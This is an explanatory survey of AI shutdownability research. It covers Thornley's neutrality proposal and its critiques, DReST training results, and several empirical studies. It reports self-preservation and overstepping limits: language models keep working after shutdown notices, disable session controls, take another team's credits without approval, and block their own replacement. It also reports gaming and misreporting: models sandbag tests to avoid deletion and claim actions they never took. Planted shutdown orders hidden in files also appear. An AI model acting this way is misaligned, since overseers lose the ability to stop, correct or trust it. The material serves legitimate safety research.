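An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be a poor safeguard. Thornley replies that, outside training, an agent never chooses between options that each guarantee a particular length of life. The chance of shutdown at the next step might be 1 per cent if the agent resists and 99 per cent if it doesn't, but a short life and a longer one are possible in both cases. He argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then change its mind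 and it would bet against that length at any odds.

The agent can therefore have a preference between resisting and allowing, and a further premise, which Thornley calls Neutrality, determines which one it prefers. If the spin of a wheel decides the flavour of your free ice cream and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. More exactly, if option X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X, however the two options affect the probabilities of the lengths.

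In his main example, training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Option | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. It allows shutdown because doing so is better by one paperclip in both comparisons. It may know that resisting would probably bring a longer run and more paperclips, but it doesn't prefer two paperclips in a long run to one in a short run.

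The same reasoning applies wherever resisting shutdown has some drawback for the agent and no benefit, when lives of the same length are compared. Thornley thinks this covers almost every situation, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

The derivation is valid, but it relies heavily on the premise about paying to shift probabilities. Thornley expects ordinary training to make agents satisfy this premise. If a coffee-fetching agent picks at random between two identical cups, its user won't want it to bribe the barista for one of them, so training will discourage the bribe. This argument is weaker when the choice is between run lengths. The agent chooses at random between lengths because its trainers rewarded it for doing so, but its user may well want a longer run and reward the agent for securing one.

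### Long-term plans

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent works to increase its user's bank balance. It can take $1 now and earn nothing later, or invest now and earn $3 at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between. Taking the dollar is better if the shutdown happens and investing is better if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't determine which to choose.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. For each possible length, the agent works out the utility it expects given a run of that length, and then adds up these figures without weighting them by how likely each length is. It chooses X over Y if

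u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

Here X₁ is what option X offers given the shortest possible run, X₂ is what it offers given the next shortest, and so on. Taking the dollar gets a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gets 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

Designers need to fix an exchange rate between lengths to get from Neutrality to this rule. They can train the agent to value an extra dollar in a short run the same as an extra dollar in a long one. Write each option as a pair, with its short-run payoff first and its long-run payoff second, so that investing is (0, 3) and taking the dollar is (1, 1). The agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.5) by Neutrality. At the exchange rate, (0, 2.5) is worth the same as (1.2, 1.3), which is better than (1, 1) at both lengths. The agent therefore prefers investing to taking the dollar, by Transitivity.

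Such an agent behaves as though it were certain it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, although its beliefs can be accurate. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's versions of utility indifference, because their agents plan as if shutdown will never come. Designers can change the exchange rate to make a Neutrality+ agent plan as though early shutdown were likely or unlikely, much as they can change the weights in causal indifference.

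### What a neutral agent will still do

A neutral agent makes no effort to avoid shutdown, even by honest means. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. People will almost certainly shut it down if it steals and almost certainly won't otherwise, and if it keeps running it will earn another $100. On average, working earns it $100 and stealing about $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing gets it $1 more whether it is shut down early or keeps running.

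Thornley accepts that this is a drawback. He replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike theft. They could repeat this until its behaviour was acceptable, so developers would need to get only POST right the first time. His reply is reassuring if the agent steals two dollars, but not if it does harm that people can't undo.

The coin problem from 2015 also returns in a milder form. Suppose an agent has made $2 after two steps. Half the time, it then gets bad news and earns nothing at a third step. The other half, it gets good news and could earn $3 more, but people have an 80 per cent chance of shutting it down first. Before the news arrives, the agent could build a robot that cuts this chance to 20 per cent. A larger share of three-step runs would then include good news, raising the expected earnings in such a run from $2.50 to $3.33.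 Two-step runs would still earn $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

Thornley replies that such commitments take resources, and that the agent no longer has a reason to resist once the news has arrived. If the agent values a dollar equally at each length of life, a robot that costs more than about 42 cents isn't worth building. The safeguard therefore depends on how many resources an agent needs to set up such a device.

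Neutrality can also fail if the agent would learn something about its own power by surviving an attempt to resist. In the paperclip example, an agent that resisted and survived might conclude that it could make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Resisting would then be better when the run is long. Thornley argues that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt, which would barely change its chances of surviving. This reply depends on how the agent interprets its own survival.

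The 2015 list also requires successors to obey shutdown commands. If a neutral agent makes helpers by copying itself, the copies will be neutral too. Thornley expects that making any other kind of helper would require a training process that people could notice. But an agent with internet access might use another company's model instead.

### Whether the gaps would close

An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it has a long run with three coins. It has no preference between this and a short run with two coins, so it may swap. It also has no preference between that short run and a long run with two coins, so it may swap again and end up with a long run and one coin fewer than it started with. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its preferences to prevent them, and so begin to rank long runs against short ones.

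Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that gaps in an agent's preferences tend to close even if nobody exploits the agent. They wrote the essay after Thornley had entered his idea in an AI alignment contest. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the change to anchovy and David vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni.

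John and David could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up a veto. If one swap would happen more often than the other, the contract can leave it to chance whether one of them has to give up his veto. Suppose giving up John's veto would change 10 per cent of outcomes from mushroom to anchovy, and giving up David's would change 20 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. If David has to give up his veto with a probability of one half, anchovy is as likely as before and 10 per cent of outcomes have moved from mushroom to pepperoni. John and David now act on a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, and that a shutdown proposal that relies on such gaps must get around their argument.

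They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several possible problems. For example, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider a swap. They might also fail to agree on a contract if they expected different offers.

Thornley replies that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it. If it has given up a long run with three coins, it refuses the long run with two. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on what it had in the past. Thornley answers that a designer only needs the behaviour to be possible.

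Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this kind of reply. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers whole plans and never follows one that is strictly worse than another it could have chosen. It would reject the two swaps above at the outset, because keeping the three coins is better than ending with two. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to choices under uncertainty.

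Such an agent might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen's analogy is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its initial choice was still arbitrary. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of, and proves that some sets of options always stay unranked. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected in a comment that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens at the first step.

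Petersen's theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to waste. John and David lose out because they refuse every swap they disagree about. An agent that plans ahead can aim for pepperoni without a contract. But the theorems are about sure losses and gains, and they don't show that an agent following the rule will let people shut it down.

Completing its preferences need not in itself make an agent dangerous. A Neutrality+ agent already has complete preferences over the options it meets outside training, because all of them are lotteries over the same lengths. The danger is that it might start to weigh lengths by their probability, as an ordinary expected utility maximiser does. Thornley acknowledges that it has a possible reason to do so, because Neutral agents violate Independence, a standard axiom which implies that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't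 change how they rank. Philosophers have described series of trades that exploit such agents too. Thornley relies on self-modification being difficult, resource-intensive and easy for people to notice, which is a practical safeguard against this version of the problem but not a proof.

### Gaps in people's preferences

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safety requires incomplete preferences, but they are concerned with gaps in people's preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow.

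Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a robot assumes people have complete preferences, it will treat a person who finds some options incomparable as less than fully rational. In the off-switch game, the robot then has less reason to defer to that person, because it expects them to make mistakes. They conclude that a system learning from people must be able to represent options as incomparable.

The other two requirements in the paper's title are uncertainty about what the person wants and non-Archimedean utilities, which can, for example, rank obedience strictly above the task. On shutdown, the paper takes the opposite approach to POST, because its agent has a definite preference between being on and being off, and the instruction determines which it prefers.

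### Rewarding variety

Training usually favours an agent that does the same thing every time. In an ordinary MDP, there is always a best policy that involves no random choice, so a trainer who wants random choice has to create a reason for it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, do this with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent performs the same task many times in a row and can't remember the earlier runs. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

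λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series of the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding before the first factor applies.

Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9. After two short runs, (i − 1)/k is 1. A third short run has N = 2, so the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.9. A long run has N = 0, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. If the first two runs had been one short and one long, the third run's reward would be multiplied by 1 whichever length the agent chose.

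An agent that remembered its earlier runs could alternate between lengths. Without memory, it does best by choosing at random. In a series of two perfect runs, the total reward is 1.949 if both have the same length and 2.054 if they differ. An agent that always chooses a long run earns 1.949, while one that chooses each length half the time earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward must choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at each length.

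### Experiments in gridworlds

In the main experiment by Thornley and colleagues, an agent moves around a small grid for four steps, or eight if it enters a square with a button that delays shutdown. In the best short run it collects a coin worth 2, and in the best long run a coin worth 3. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, using a simple form of REINFORCE.

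Neutrality here is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and scored 0.199 on neutrality and 0.936 on usefulness. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.995 and 0.900.

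The interruptibility guarantee for Q-learning doesn't extend to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Standard versions of Q-learning, in turn, can't learn to choose at random in the way DReST requires.

In a realistic task, trainers wouldn't know the exact value of m, so Thornley and colleagues ran a test without dividing by it. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, though an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89 per cent of the time. They argue that even a biased random choice is enough, since an agent that used resources to shift the odds further could have chosen its favoured length directly.

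Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks, trained with two common policy-gradient algorithms (PPO and A2C), and to grids that the agents hadn't seen in training. On these new grids, DReST agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. They were also more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

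### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to fine-tune two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four labelled options: the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. Both models then split their choices almost evenly between the best short run and the best long run on kinds of task that hadn't appeared in training.

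A second test came closer to the shutdown problem. Its 500 prompts had the same structure as the paperclip example. One option left the chance of shutdown unchanged, while the other made a longer run more likely, which raised the expected score even though the score at each length was lower. The models had never trained on prompts that involved probabilities.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
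|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a long run in the first test | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is evidence for the step from POST to Neutrality, because training on random choice between fixed lengths made the models less willing to give something up for more time. General randomness wouldn't explain this, since it would have pushed the probabilities towards one half. But Neutrality requires the probability of making such a trade to be zero, and if developers sampled answers from these models in the usual way, Qwen would still make it on about three prompts in ten.

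The two models appear to have learned different things, judging by their responses to the control prompts. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised the score at every length, as Neutrality predicts. Llama remained reluctant, which looks more like a general aversion to influencing shutdown. An earlier version of the experiment used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and prompts stating that the model could influence a human overseer. DReST training reduced how often the model did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

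These tests are very different from agentic work. The prompts state the costs and probabilities, and the model only has to choose a label. An agent at work would have to notice for itself that an action affects its shutdown and estimate what that action costs. The models also had no tools, no long task to finish and no actual shutdown to avoid. Cullen and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to each option instead of having them write out their answers.

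Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on agents that use computers and browse the web. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, so it might provide suitable tests. Cullen and colleagues also leave open whether POST is easier to train robustly than alignment with human preferences. If it isn't, POST may fail in the same cases as the safeguards it is supposed to back up.

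### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that people often have good reason to want a longer run. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. A standard agent presses the button and collects both available coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. Both agents still get the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

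The loss can be arbitrarily large. If a short run yielded 1 coin and a long run 100, the standard agent would collect 100 coins and the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but that an agent maximising it would always choose the longer run and so violate POST.

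Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. He replies that refusing to pay is a mistake only if you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen, and that a POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad is concerned with what its users lose, and they may have a preference between long and short runs.

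Thornley could also reply that agents outside training don't choose between fixed lengths, and that a Neutrality+ agent will still invest for the long term. That removes the random choice between two steps and five, but it doesn't solve the whole problem, because the agent that steals $2 and gives up a likely $100 is also ignoring the value of a longer run, and is doing so outside training.

A neutral agent gives up only the benefits that depend on when shutdown comes. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot can still prefer to avoid it. In his example, a litter-collecting robot has four steps left before shutdown. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting four pieces of litter or none. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it is certain to collect three. Shutdown comes after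 four steps either way, so the robot compares an average of two pieces with three and waits.

Thorstad regards the lost performance as a safety tax, and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents without POST are to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues found that DReST needed little extra training, but that result doesn't measure the lost performance. They plan to measure how much neutral agents achieve when the score also counts the benefits of a longer run.

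## How trained language models respond to shutdown requests

Cullen and colleagues made two small language models less willing to give something up for a longer run, but those models only had to pick a labelled answer. In other experiments, researchers gave models tools and a task, announced a shutdown and recorded what happened. Nobody had written a utility function for these models or built them according to any of the theoretical designs, so the experiments show how models tend to behave after ordinary training.

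### A shutdown notice in a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* in 2026. According to Thorstad's account, thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

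Schlatter and his colleagues then tried clearer instructions. When the user told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's resistance only to 67 per cent. An instruction that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction" finally reduced it to 2 per cent.

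Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that one model out of thirteen accounts for most of the remaining resistance, and that nothing the models did in the experiment could cause serious harm. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from an experiment with maths problems. But Grok 4 still resisted in most runs when plainly instructed to allow shutdown, and the better results of the other twelve models would have been little help to a company that deployed it.

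In February 2026, Palisade Research showed that a language model controlling a physical robot could also resist shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance rarer, but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

### Confusing instructions

The rival explanation is that the models didn't know which of two instructions to follow. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the maths test in several versions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so it would lose its completed work if it was shut down before then.

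| Version of the test | Runs in which the model accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
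| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

These figures come from a stricter measure than Palisade's, which counted any action other than immediately running the command as a failure, even an attempt to submit the answers early. When the model failed after a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the model to someone in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early, and who assumes that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

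With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs each. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for surviving. They regard the behaviour as a warning about accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

DeepMind's remedy ranked the instructions and also told the model to keep running the command. DeepMind had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explaining how to comply. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test.

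The Palisade researchers replied that they never claimed the models had a survival motive. They agree that the behaviour comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they don't agree that one sentence about which instruction takes precedence fixes it, because some models still resisted shutdown when they tested that sentence. They also point out that there are so many possible prompts that a long enough search can find one that removes almost any behaviour. They say it is harder to find a prompt that produces a behaviour developers have trained against, and they found this one on roughly their second attempt.

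Both groups think the models were trying to finish their work. They still disagree about how reliably an instruction can stop the models.

### 63,000 shutdown tests

A single maths test can't settle that, so later researchers looked for ways to vary the situation. *ShutdownMod* cuts off a recording of an agent's work, inserts a shutdown request and prompts a model to respond as if it had done the work so far.

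The researchers took 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). They tested seven models with six messages at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The messages were a plain request to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production emergency, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, and a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget.

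Each model's instructions identified a trusted operator by a cryptographic key. The model could stop without checking the request's signature, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask a controller to check the signature before deciding.

Models failed to comply with shutdown requests in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Three models with downloadable weights account for most of these failures. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.5 per cent and Kimi K3 in 3.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to comply in at most 1.1 per cent of tests on SWE-bench and on Terminal-Bench, and complied in every test on SWE-chat.

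Average failure rates can hide much higher rates for particular combinations of model and message. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1 per cent of requests overall, but with 18.2 per cent of the plain requests to stop. Failure rates also varied with the timing of the request. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, when it more often had work that was nearly finished. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it became less likely to call the request suspicious.

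In most of the failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued the next command for its task without explicitly refusing or postponing the shutdown. A company that watched only for explicit refusals would miss these failures.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it was that a transcript came from an evaluation. They gave scores of about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave to transcripts from real use. The low rates on SWE-chat are therefore somewhat more reassuring than the same rates would be on a benchmark, at least for software work. Even the SWE-chat test ends with the model's reply, though. The researchers blocked the model's commands and didn't check whether a model that agreed to stop would stay stopped.

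### Who is giving the order

The researchers had first run the six messages as plain text, without a trusted operator, a signature or a way to check one. In those runs models failed to comply about 12 per cent of the time across the two benchmarks, and failure rates on Terminal-Bench rose sharply for several models. The researchers also hid the emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its work, 32 times for each model. An agent should ignore such an order, because anyone able to edit a file could have written it.

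| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

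When models could not verify who sent a shutdown request, those that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to obey planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second for corrigibility in the third column, but the fourth column shows that it was also the most likely to obey a planted request. Fable 5's 23 per cent compliance rate is less alarming than it looks, because the model stopped for only one planted request and complied every time on the same benchmark once it could verify the sender.

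The signature may not explain the whole effect. The protocol also included advance notice that a trusted operator might stop the model, and a reminder with every request. Models that called a request suspicious on Terminal-Bench seldom checked it. An experiment that removed only the signature would separate its effect from that of the advance notice.

None of the theorems covers an agent that is unsure whether a shutdown request really comes from a human. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent directly observes whether the button is pressed, and Holtman's model contains a variable that is true exactly when people have pressed it. The human in an off-switch game can make mistakes, and in Neth's hotel example a noisy line can make her answer misleading, but the robot never doubts that it is dealing with her.

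The models of the button leave out how an agent should treat orders that may be forged. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order loses 10 units of value, stopping for a forged one loses 2 in work, and the other two cases lose nothing. If q is the probability that an order is forged, the average loss is 2q from stopping and 10(1 − q) from carrying on, so the agent should stop unless q is above about 83 per cent. But q can rise once strangers learn that the agent stops for anyone, because they can send as many forged orders as they like. A sensible agent will then start to ignore unsigned orders, including the genuine ones. Solving this requires better evidence about the sender, or a switch for the operators that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, rather than greater willingness to obey.

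*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends system-level controls that can slow, pause, isolate or end an agent. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing what the agent has done, which a stop command alone doesn't do. These controls still have to authenticate the operator, but engineers know much more about securing a login than about how a language model identifies who is talking to it.

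### The reasons models give

*ShutdownMod* used a separate model to sort failures by the explanations the tested models wrote. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of failures and put the task first in 22 per cent. On SWE-chat, putting the task first was the most common reason, at 26 per cent. On SWE-bench, the models said they were nearly finished in 14 per cent of failures and gave no reason in more than half.

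Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, since 61 per cent of those on SWE-chat came after the controller had confirmed the signature. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Another time it responded to the budget warning by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

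Some failures look like slips, with no obvious motive. In 18.5 per cent of failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop without requesting a delay or mentioning unfinished work, but then chose the option to postpone.

The models' explanations are weak evidence of why they acted, because an explanation is more text from the same network and can be wrong. The researchers say their labels don't establish underlying motivation. Changing one feature of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes gives better evidence.

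### Forbidden shortcuts

*ShutdownMod* measures what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score, even though it would break the 2015 rule against preventing the shutdown button from being pressed. Testing for this behavior requires giving the model some influence over whether the request is sent.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven office-like tasks. In one, an agent has to finish some analyses before its machine goes out of service, and it can either apply for an extension or interfere with the controls that will end its session. In another, a cloud service is running short of credit, and the agent can ask for more or take some from another team without approval. Ten models tried every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680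 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The total mixes different situations, since the rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions and were vague in a third. Results for the other five versions can be calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2 per cent. When the researchers blocked the official route, models took it in 37 of 210 runs, nearly 18 per cent.

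Dramatic language made no such difference. Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut, and adding a threat to their existence lowered the rate by half a percentage point. The shortcut's usefulness mattered more. Among versions that permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped with the task and in less than 1 per cent when it didn't.

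In most runs where the model took a shortcut, it had tried the official route first. For example, GLM-5.1 reduced its use of the cloud service as far as it safely could, was still 500 credits short, and took them from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the users. The models seem to have been improvising under a deadline. This is less serious than scheming, but it can still disable a shutdown control.

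### Letting the model decide

The highest rates on newer models come from *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test that gives the agent no order. A simulated person raises a problem involving the agent, waits for the agent to discover how the solution would affect it, and then leaves the decision to the agent. The right decision might be to shut itself down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault.

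Agents resisted the change in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 conversations across 15 models, and in 70 per cent of those cases the change never happened. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 4 per cent of its conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 61 per cent, though Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

Zhang and colleagues define resistance broadly. In 43 per cent of Haiku's cases, the model handed the decision back to the person, which they counted as delay because the person had already delegated the choice. But an agent that asks a human whether it should exist is not obviously less corrigible than one that decides alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases are harder to excuse, since 55 per cent involved covert behaviour, such as claiming an action it hadn't taken, and in nearly nine in ten the model blocked the change.

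When the agent had less to lose, because the solution restricted it instead of deleting it, the share of conversations in which its resistance blocked the change fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Cases in which the agent mentioned its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all conversations, while cases in which it mentioned the task stayed at 12 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what would be harmed. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave deliberately wrong answers in 24 per cent of conversations when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. In other pairs, agents resisted more when something other than the agent was at stake. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of conversations, but in 54 per cent when the memory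 held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Agents resisted a budget cut slightly more often when it would remove an ordinary tool than when it would remove the agent itself.

When a trusted operator told it to stop, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply about 1 per cent of the time or less. It took the shortcut in 17 per cent of its runs in *Instrumental Choices*, and it resisted in 64 per cent of conversations in which a person let it decide its own fate. The measures differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but a model can evidently obey orders well and still choose badly when it has none. A low rate in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in the other.

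This may also explain why threats matter in some studies and not in others. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be wiped and replaced didn't make it disobey a clear instruction, and an existential threat didn't lead models to take more forbidden shortcuts. But in the *SurvAIval* scenarios, which left the choice to the agent, whether the agent faced deletion or restriction was the strongest influence Zhang and colleagues found.

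### Training data with side effects

Developers might respond by training models to accept shutdown, but how a model reacts to shutdown can also change unintentionally. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject. Resisting shutdown was one of the eight behaviours they looked for.

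Each set held about 150 questions and answers. A search program proposed sets, trained a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) on them, scored its answers to test questions and kept the sets that worked. The search produced 6,575 sets, with at least 517 for every behaviour. Ye and colleagues also tried the sets on five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and about 72 per cent of the sets had the same effect on all five.

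Twenty-one machine-learning researchers had trouble predicting these effects. After reading examples from 64 of the sets, they guessed correctly what each would do 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Random guesses were right so often because most sets changed several behaviours at once, and two thirds of the 64 increased resistance to shutdown, including many that the search had produced for another purpose.

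That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. Ye and colleagues think the original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and that training on their sets made it more willing to engage. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The models only answered single questions and had no shutdown to resist, so the study doesn't show that ordinary data will make a working agent resist its operators. It does show that developers can't tell from reading the data whether a model's stated attitude to shutdown will survive the next round of training, so they have to test it again after each round.

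Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumed that training leaves many goals possible and that each of them is equally likely. These results support the first assumption but not the second, because the same data tended to push different models in the same direction.

### Which theories predicted any of this

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one critic argued that a drive to finish the task is an example of instrumental convergence rather than an alternative to it, much like Omohundro's chess robot resisting being unplugged. In the critic's view, the model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out in each session that staying on helps it finish the task. The critic expects training on longer tasks to strengthen this reasoning, and thinks explicit instructions will suppress it only in the cases they mention.

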